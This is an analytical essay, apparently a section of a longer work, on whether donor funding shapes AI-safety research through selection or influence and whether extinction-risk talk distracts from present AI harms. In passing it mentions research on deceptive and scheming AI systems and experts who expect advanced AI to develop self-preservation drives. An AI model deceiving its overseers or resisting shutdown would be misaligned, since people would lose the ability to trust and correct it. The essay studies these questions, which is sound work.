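Most researchers funded by donors who are worried about AI share that worry. This may be due to selection, where donors choose people who already agree with them and people who disagree don't apply. Or it may be due to influence, where the money changes what researchers study, say or believe. Critics who say that money shapes the field usually mean influence, but much of their evidence fits selection just as well.

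Some kinds of influence are also more worrying than others. A grant for research on deceptive AI systems is meant to get researchers to study that topic, so it isn't alarming when they do. It would be worse if researchers hid their doubts for fear of losing the next grant, or came to think extinction more likely because everyone around them was paid to work on extinction risk.

### How donors build a field

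Field-building often begins with students. Donors pay for campus groups, reading courses and free career advice, notably from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that also runs a large job board. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, described the typical recruits in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said most had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied physics or philosophy. They tended to read the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

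The MATS programme trains early-career researchers by pairing them with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years, until getting in was nearly as hard as it is at Harvard. Many researchers then go to AI companies, universities or non-profits such as METR, which tests what new models can do. Donors also approach established academics. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. Ahmed said in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that the professors saw this as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

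Researchers often publish on preprint servers, and some post their findings first on LessWrong. A more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors only after existing members trust them, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Speed is one reason for avoiding conferences and journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has heard other reasons from safety researchers outside universities: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, or they don't know how to write a machine learning paper.

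Some of these people eventually help donors decide what to fund. The Future Fund gave more than a hundred people their own budgets to distribute. METR has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. In 2023, Open Philanthropy sought advice more openly by holding an essay contest for arguments that might change its estimates of AI risk.

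People in every specialised field have some professional and personal ties to each other. Cancer researchers review each other's grant applications, and academics marry each other. AI safety has unusually few donors, and its people live unusually close together, many of them in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Transformer warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth.

### Ahmed's study of the safety community

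The fullest study of this system is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. The five researchers, then at Princeton, call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes its research as an ethnography of the AI safety community. The research began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund and examined four places where the community forms its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student joins a campus group to meet like-minded people, reads the forums, chooses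 a career based on what they say, and later writes papers and posts that the next student reads. Members then carry the ideas into companies, universities and government.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that people with money had deliberately created a "funnel" that draws scientists into one ideology. The study is about how the community maintains itself, and it documents the funnel well. But it doesn't compare people who went through the funnel with similar people who didn't, so it can't show how many would have ended up with the same beliefs anyway.

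Some of Ahmed's findings also complicate the claim that people believe what they are paid to believe. She told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or accepted longtermism. Over the years she had met people in effective altruist merchandise who said they just liked the community. She also pointed out that people who want to stop AI development altogether are not particularly well funded. If donors were simply paying to spread fear, they should have funded this group first.

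Safety researchers also disagree with each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but he found more opposition to such views than he had expected. Seventeen interviews published by a safety organisation can't establish how common dissent is, but they make it hard to describe the field as sharing one set of beliefs.

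The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was an accidental test of how far the community depended on one donor. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors what their study would be worth if the whole community had dissolved a year later. The community grew instead, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that it needed Bankman-Fried's money to survive, because other donors kept giving and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month.

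### Two camps that seldom write together

If donors had created a separate research community, one would expect its members to publish mostly with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this pattern in papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Fewer than a tenth of the papers (609) contained both safety and ethics keywords. In the co-author network, which leaves out anyone with a single paper, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

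In the same data, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, or 51 per cent, had used keywords from both sides somewhere in their work. This probably overstates how many people work in both fields, since it includes any safety researcher who mentions fairness once. But it suggests that the two camps overlap more in their interests than in their co-authorship.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the camps depend on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from safety researchers to ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of the concentration is a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific people have many connections. The test of distance is better evidence of a divide, since 16.9 per cent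 of safety-ethics pairs were connected within five steps, against 21.5 per cent with random labels.

None of this evidence measures funding. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding, conferences and university departments among the things that sustain the divide, but they have no data on who paid for the papers. Differences in method may explain much of the divide. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers placed less value on studies of human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines. A researcher who trains neural networks and one who interviews welfare claimants would have trouble writing a paper together even if they had the same donor. But funding also has some effect on methods, because researchers learn from calls for proposals and fellowships which methods funders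 value.

### Money and the choice of subject

The subjects of conference papers don't closely match the donors' fears. *Whose Safety?* classified 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were about scheming, keeping control of untrustworthy systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons.

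One explanation is that work on catastrophe mostly appears on forums and in company reports, which the study did not count. Another is that much safety research has little to do with extinction. A company that sells a chatbot wants it to follow instructions and resist misuse, even if nobody there knows Bostrom's work on extinction risk. Both explanations are probably true. The second means that critics can't attribute all the growth of safety research to donors, and that donors can't cite all of it as evidence that academics share their fears.

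Donors' influence on which topics are popular within the field is easier to see. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 761 papers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is himself very worried about extinction, has called the surge of interest in one branch of it "misguided". Transformer quotes him blaming "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, made the point more lightly in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

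Research on other sciences suggests that funding can influence what scientists study, but that doing so is expensive. The economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when America's National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount to move them even slightly from their existing work. Students should be far cheaper to attract because they have no existing work to leave, and field-building is largely aimed at them.

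Employers influence researchers too, sometimes in the opposite direction from donors. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers and blog posts "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Another former OpenAI researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. A researcher who leaves a donor-funded non-profit to escape pressure to worry about AI may face pressure at a company to worry less, at least in public.

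### How selection changes a field

Selection can change what a field believes without changing anyone's mind, because it determines who gets to stay in the field. Suppose half of all applicants for safety jobs think extinction is a serious possibility, and employers hire only from that half. After a few years nearly everyone in the field thinks so, and a journalist who asks the experts will find a consensus that the hiring produced.

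Some people in the movement openly defend this sort of filter. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash discusses three people who left a research organisation that donors had supported to reduce extinction risk, and who then used what they had learned in a way casebash thought would speed up AI. casebash argues that donors now have less reason to support the organisation, so such organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. This makes sense for a donor, since a charity for the blind would also prefer staff who care about blindness. The filter does more harm in a research field, because it removes the people most likely to notice if the field's main assumption is wrong.

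Hiring acquaintances is a milder filter. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet. If sceptics socialise in different circles, this preference can exclude them without anyone intending it.

### The "Democratising Risk" case

The best-known complaint about donors' influence came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. In December 2021 they published "Democratising Risk", which criticised the study of existential risk for relying on what they called a techno-utopian approach. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper was the most emotionally draining work either of them had done. They wrote 28 versions, had more than 20 people review the paper, and lost friends, collaborators and mentors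 over whether to publish it.

According to Cremer, some reviewers tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars privately told her and Kemp that criticising the movement's central figures might end their chances of getting money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified.

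William MacAskill replied that he was sorry to hear it, and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The next year, effective altruists held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest rewarded some sceptical essays, including one which argued that AI systems are less than 1 per cent likely to become deceptive by default. These prizes are evidence against the claim that funders simply censor their critics. But disputing a probability is safer than saying that a handful of donors have too much power, which was closer to Cremer and Kemp's complaint.

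One such case can show that the fear existed and that it affected people senior enough to give advice. The fear can affect what researchers write even if no donor punishes anyone, because a researcher who expects trouble may write about something else. The case can't show how common this is, since Cremer and Kemp did publish their paper and an abandoned paper leaves no trace. Cremer reported that other effective altruists thanked them privately and said they wouldn't have dared to write such a paper.

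Cremer also observed that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That points to loyalty at least as much as to money. The two are hard to separate in a small field. *What just happened?*, a post on the field's failures, treats them together, saying people hesitate to consider alternatives because they want to remain in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security".

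### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Fear of intelligent machines predates these donors' grants. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine "dominance" would come nearer as machines became more efficient. But a few early warnings don't explain why so many people in the field worry today, and defenders of AI safety usually point instead to eminent living scientists who became concerned on their own.

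Geoffrey Hinton is their best example. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he worked there for a decade before leaving in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said recent language models had persuaded him that digital intelligence might soon surpass human intelligence. There is no public sign that the safety donors had supported him before then, and his financial ties were to a company with good reason to play down the danger. He did have personal ties to people who were worried, including his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

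In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute Yoshua Bengio founded, for safety research by him and several colleagues. By his own account, he didn't take the risk of extinction seriously until early 2023, after ChatGPT came out. That delay of more than five years suggests the grant alone didn't change his mind. He has since moved closer to the donors. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025, started with money from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

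Stuart Russell is a clear case of a funder selecting a researcher who was already worried about AI risk. As early as 1995, he and Peter Norvig asked in their widely used AI textbook what would happen if the field succeeded, and by 2014 he was warning about superintelligence in the press. Open Philanthropy became the main early funder of his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

Three famous men don't represent thousands of researchers. The examples of Hinton and Russell do rule out the strongest version of the critics' claim, that eminent scientists believe in the danger only because donors pay them to. But a 24-year-old on a fellowship can't ignore donors the way a tenured professor or a retired Nobel laureate can.

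### What predicts concern among experts

Surveys also include less prominent researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest, questioning thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Roughly 40 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. Most of them work for universities and companies and have never had a grant from an effective altruist. Their answers are the best evidence that concern has spread well beyond the people whom donors pay. However, donors helped to pay for the survey, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

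Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined why some experts worry about existential risk from AI and others don't. He invited 1,090 people and 111 responded, two-thirds of them academic researchers. Respondents tended to fall into two groups. One regards AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

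The least worried respondents were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes, or knew it only by name. Field concludes that better explanations of such concepts would help safety researchers communicate. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means many respondents accept the general worry without knowing the specialist terms.

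This may be because understanding the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. Familiarity is also hard to interpret because one of the four safety terms Field asked about was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Few people meet that phrase outside LessWrong and the courses that donors pay for. Familiarity may therefore partly measure people's contact with field-building, which is the influence the critics suspect.

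Field's comparison of professions is even weaker. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship that he was affiliated with. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. They rarely disagreed about present facts or values. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why guests argue as they do. But evidence for such forecasts and causal claims is scarce, which gives a person's friends, employer and donors more room to influence what that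 person believes.

None of these studies reports who paid for the respondents' work, and no major survey of AI experts appears to have collected this information. Field compared people by profession, and Bo and colleagues compared them by discipline. A question about respondents' main sources of income and grants over the past five years would take a minute to answer. The answers wouldn't show whether funding changes researchers' views or goes to people who already hold them, but they would show how closely concern is associated with funding.

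### How to separate selection from influence

Finding out whether funding changes researchers' views or goes to people who already hold them requires following the same people over time. A donor or a fellowship such as MATS could ask all applicants, before making any decisions, how likely they think extinction from AI is, what they plan to study, and whether they would publish a criticism of the field. An independent team would keep the answers and ask again three years later. It would then compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be much alike, so the rejected applicants would show roughly what would have happened to the others without the money.

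The table gives invented answers to the question about extinction.

| Group | Before the decision | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly funded | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Narrowly refused | 12% | 16% | +4 points |
| AI researchers who never applied | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

After three years, the funded researchers are 10 points more worried than those who never applied. Seven of those points reflect selection, since they were there before anyone was paid. The effect of the grant is the change among the funded minus the change among the refused, or 6 − 4 = 2 points. The remaining point arose because applicants' worry increased more than non-applicants' did, even without a grant. A critic who saw only the final gap might attribute all 10 points to the money.

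The team could do the same with research topics by classifying each person's papers before and after the decision. This should be easier than measuring beliefs, because the papers already exist and nobody can adjust their answers to please a donor.

Real data would be harder to interpret. Some refused applicants would get money from another donor with similar views, which would make the grant's effect look smaller than it is. Others would leave research and stop answering. Some people also adjust their plans before they apply, to suit what they think the donor wants, so part of the influence would already show up in the "before" answers. And if donors have changed attitudes across the whole field, the comparison would miss that change completely, because it would affect funded and refused applicants alike.

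The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 offers a way around some of these difficulties. Its grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their opinions or the quality of their work. Because the fund published many of its grants and most researchers' papers are public, someone could compare what the grantees wrote before and after the collapse, alongside the work of similar researchers whose donors stayed solvent. If the grantees moved away from extinction risk, the money had been keeping them on the subject. If they carried on unpaid or found another way to continue, their concern about extinction was probably sincere.

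## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics call talk of extinction a distraction because journalists, lawmakers and grant-makers have limited time and money, and what they spend on one danger they can't spend on another. Present harms could therefore have received less attention and money even if donors have only ever funded people who already feared extinction.

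### The distraction argument

In an interview with Fortune (2023), Gebru argued that people who say a language model might one day think for itself treat a tool as if it were responsible for what its makers do. A company can then claim that its system is so powerful that nobody knows what it will do, when in fact the company chose to build it for profit. She called this "extremely distracting" and said it took attention away from real harms.

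Three years later she was more specific about who benefits, naming Musk, Altman and Amodei in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award. In her view, they market their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable those systems are, and they lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules it is supposed to obey.

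Many others have argued that worrying about extinction distracts from present harms, and not all of them are hostile to the industry. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, worried that concern about extinction would draw money and lawmakers' attention away from existing harms. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted people to focus on current problems instead of futuristic predictions.

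The argument depends on three premises: people have limited attention or money for the dangers of AI, extinction risk takes up some of it, and that share would otherwise have gone to present harms. The first two are easy to accept. Ministers have limited time, and since 2023 some have spent a little of it on extinction risk. The argument succeeds only if they would otherwise have spent that time on present harms such as biased hiring software, rather than on unrelated matters such as trade policy.

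Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present harms. It now runs 200, with 120 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent, but readers get 40 more articles about them. Critics tend to cite shares and defenders tend to cite totals, but neither figure shows whether the extinction debate drew attention from present harms. That depends on how many articles the newspaper would have run on present harms had nobody mentioned extinction. If it would have run 150, the debate displaced 30. If it would have run only 90, and ran more because the extinction story persuaded the editor to hire an AI reporter, the debate added 30.

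### Swoboda and colleagues' analysis

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest philosophical treatment of this argument. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, was at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The paper reconstructs the argument from newspapers and blogs, including a post by Thorstad. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that if these effects are real, they distract from present harms.

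Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already rich and powerful, and their counterparts in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down dangers.

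They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini model produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the images "unacceptable". Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

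Swoboda and colleagues conclude that claims that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms are largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, an engineer worried about bias might clean a model's training data, which an engineer worried about extinction might consider useless.

Swoboda and colleagues are convincing about investment, but less so about companies. An executive who apologises for a scandal already in the headlines has little choice, so his apology doesn't show which dangers companies prefer to discuss when they have a choice. Their reconstruction also leaves limited attention out of its premises. They address this only at the end, where they reply that attention isn't always zero-sum. That is true, but it leaves open how often, and where, attention is zero-sum.

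The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, gave *Nature* a similar answer in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, since responsible regulation has to deal with both. Critics doubt that people care about both in practice, which researchers can test, though few would deny that it is possible.

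### What happened when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

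They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. The first group's were about existential risks, the second's about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

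The table shows how the group that read about existential risks differed from the group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
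| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
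| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the seven figures for those harms should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from chance. The negative figure comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This drop did not appear in the third and largest study, but that study had no British participants, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

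Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally. This suggests that few of them reasoned, as Tegmark did, that no other issue would matter after extinction.

These are good experiments, and they make it hard to argue that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias and job losses. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, so nobody had to choose between concerns. Hoes and Gilardi also chose what participants read. Outside an experiment, an article about extinction might distract readers by taking the place of one about welfare algorithms.

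This kind of displacement is more likely in institutions. An editor has one front page, a parliamentary committee a few days for hearings, and a foundation an annual budget. Each has to turn down one thing to do another, even if everyone involved would rate both harms ten out of ten. Hoes worded the finding carefully in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

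The public may never have paid much attention to extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages about AI, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. But officials can take an issue seriously even when the public is not concerned about it.

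### Newspapers

Extinction accounts for a modest share of news coverage of AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that reported a negative effect of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
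|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8). This would be surprising if existential risk mainly diverted the attention of people who care about discrimination.

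The count has weaknesses. When Allaham and colleagues checked a sample, about 15 per cent of the model's labels were plainly wrong. They couldn't include articles behind paywalls, so the count leaves out much of what ministers and executives read. They gave a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story. Averaging over almost three years also obscures coverage in the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out within ten weeks of each other.

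The contrast is much smaller between broader categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that 20.2 per cent of the American articles it analysed covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0 per cent covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. But the safety category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as dangerous capabilities, so its share greatly overstates how much journalists wrote about extinction.

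Media coverage of AI's dangers in general has grown. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language that signals danger in 37.7 per cent of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8 per cent afterwards. The language of warning became about three times as common. Articles also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones, and such vague warnings don't help people who have lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm.

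Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or rose while extinction was in the news. All this fits the view that coverage of extinction added to coverage of AI's present harms instead of replacing it, but doesn't prove it, because ChatGPT gave journalists many other reasons to write about those harms at the same time. Without the pause letter, present harms might have received even more coverage in 2023.

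### The summit at Bletchley Park

The critics have a better case about the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The UK government's introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the focus to the dangers that people would misuse the most advanced models, for example to make biological weapons, or lose control of them. Four of the first day's eight roundtables were about risks. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), three of these dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. The fourth covered all other effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality.

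Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that more than 100 civil society organisations, experts and campaigners had protested to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In a letter that UNI Global Union also published, they wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. They described a closed-door event preoccupied with remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules.

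The government anticipated this criticism and said that it didn't mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation. It thought that existing international processes and each country's own policies could deal with these better. This division of labour is reasonable only if those policies and processes do address these problems, and the domestic policy that the government cited, a white paper from March 2023, proposed no new legal duties initially.

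The summit gave some attention to social harms, which a UK government discussion paper written for it covered alongside misuse and loss of control. Participants in the fourth roundtable also used the language of extinction risk, concluding that existing models posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

Present harms clearly got the smaller share of the summit's agenda, but they might not have got more without the extinction debate. Britain called the summit because of worry about the dangers of advanced models, and without that worry it probably would not have happened. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to one on climate, which nobody expects to spend half its time on litter or local habitat loss.

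The government's decision in September 2023 to rename its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce is less famous but may be better evidence of displacement, because an existing organisation with a budget narrowed its focus. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had complained that "frontier model" was a moving target that excluded existing models from regulation and attention. The taskforce's original task, though, was to help Britain build and adopt AI models safely, so the change may have taken more from industrial policy than from work on discrimination.

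*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) makes the complaint more generally. It describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks that dominate policy, citing the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI as examples. To show what policymakers overlook, it reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms into 14 categories, at the level of individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers discuss bias and discrimination.

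The review establishes that evidence of present harm was abundant by 2023. It doesn't measure how much attention policymakers gave that evidence, then or before extinction became a prominent topic. Policymakers were neglecting academic research on social problems long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so if they neglected this evidence too, concern about extinction may not be the reason.

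### Laws that cover both

The clearest evidence against the distraction argument comes from government policy. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order also addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including its provisions on both present harms and future dangers.

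The European Union's AI Act allows a rough comparison of lawmakers' priorities before and after ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI in hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, including stricter ones for models that pose "systemic" risks. The final law of 2024 kept the earlier set of rules alongside the new one. However, negotiators spent some of their last weeks arguing about general-purpose models, and they might have used that time to strengthen the rules on face recognition.

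Similarly, in a single 2025 session, California's legislators passed one law requiring large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and another to protect users of companion chatbots, especially children. These examples show that a legislature can act on both present harms and catastrophic risks, and that lawmakers who worry about one are often willing to regulate the other. They don't show that present harms received as much protection as they would have if lawmakers had not been concerned about catastrophic risks.

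### Conferences, companies and grants

The research literature has changed more than the law. *Whose Safety?* counts 34 safety papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, an increase from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, or from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Both shares grew while the share of papers on other subjects fell from about 95 to 88 per cent, so safety didn't grow by taking ethics' share.

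At the seven conferences on machine learning and language technology, the share of papers on ethics fell somewhat, to 4.2 per cent in 2025. Without the safety boom, some of those 1,282 papers might have been about ethics. But most were technical studies of how models work or how to attack them, and their writers would more likely have chosen another technical subject than the treatment of welfare claimants.

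The number of papers about race grew from 17 to 69, at about the same rate as ethics research as a whole. Almost none of this work was in AI safety, where only 8 of 2,182 papers mention race and none names Black communities. Some of it would count as safety research under any definition. For example, several studies found that filters for toxic language, which are safety measures, work badly for speakers of African American English, but the researchers presented these findings as ethics.

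*Whose Safety?* finds the same omission in the frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish. These documents list the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Nearly all the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most do not require a company to act on racial discrimination, even if it finds that its model works much worse for Black users.

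NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use. The excuse that such a document can't cover discrimination is therefore false.

Even so, the omission isn't evidence that concern about extinction has drawn attention from present harms. Companies began to publish these frameworks in 2023 because of concern about catastrophic risks, and without that concern they would probably have published none. *Whose Safety?* identifies a future danger. The frameworks influence which tests people build, and the tests influence which research gets funding. If regulators adopt the companies' list of dangers as their definition of safety, discrimination could lose attention that it would otherwise have had.

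In grant-making, whether concern about extinction diverts money from present harms depends on where donors would otherwise have given it. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, the money would probably go to pandemic prevention or bed nets, since it has no programme on algorithmic discrimination. Foundations that fund work on present harms did not cut that funding when extinction became a prominent topic. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League grew even faster.

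Grants take months to arrange, so Ford may have made these decisions before the extinction debate began. But the ten foundations announced their pledge of more than $200 million for AI in the public interest on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. The attention the summit brought to AI may have helped critics of its agenda raise money for their own priorities.

### The word "speculative"

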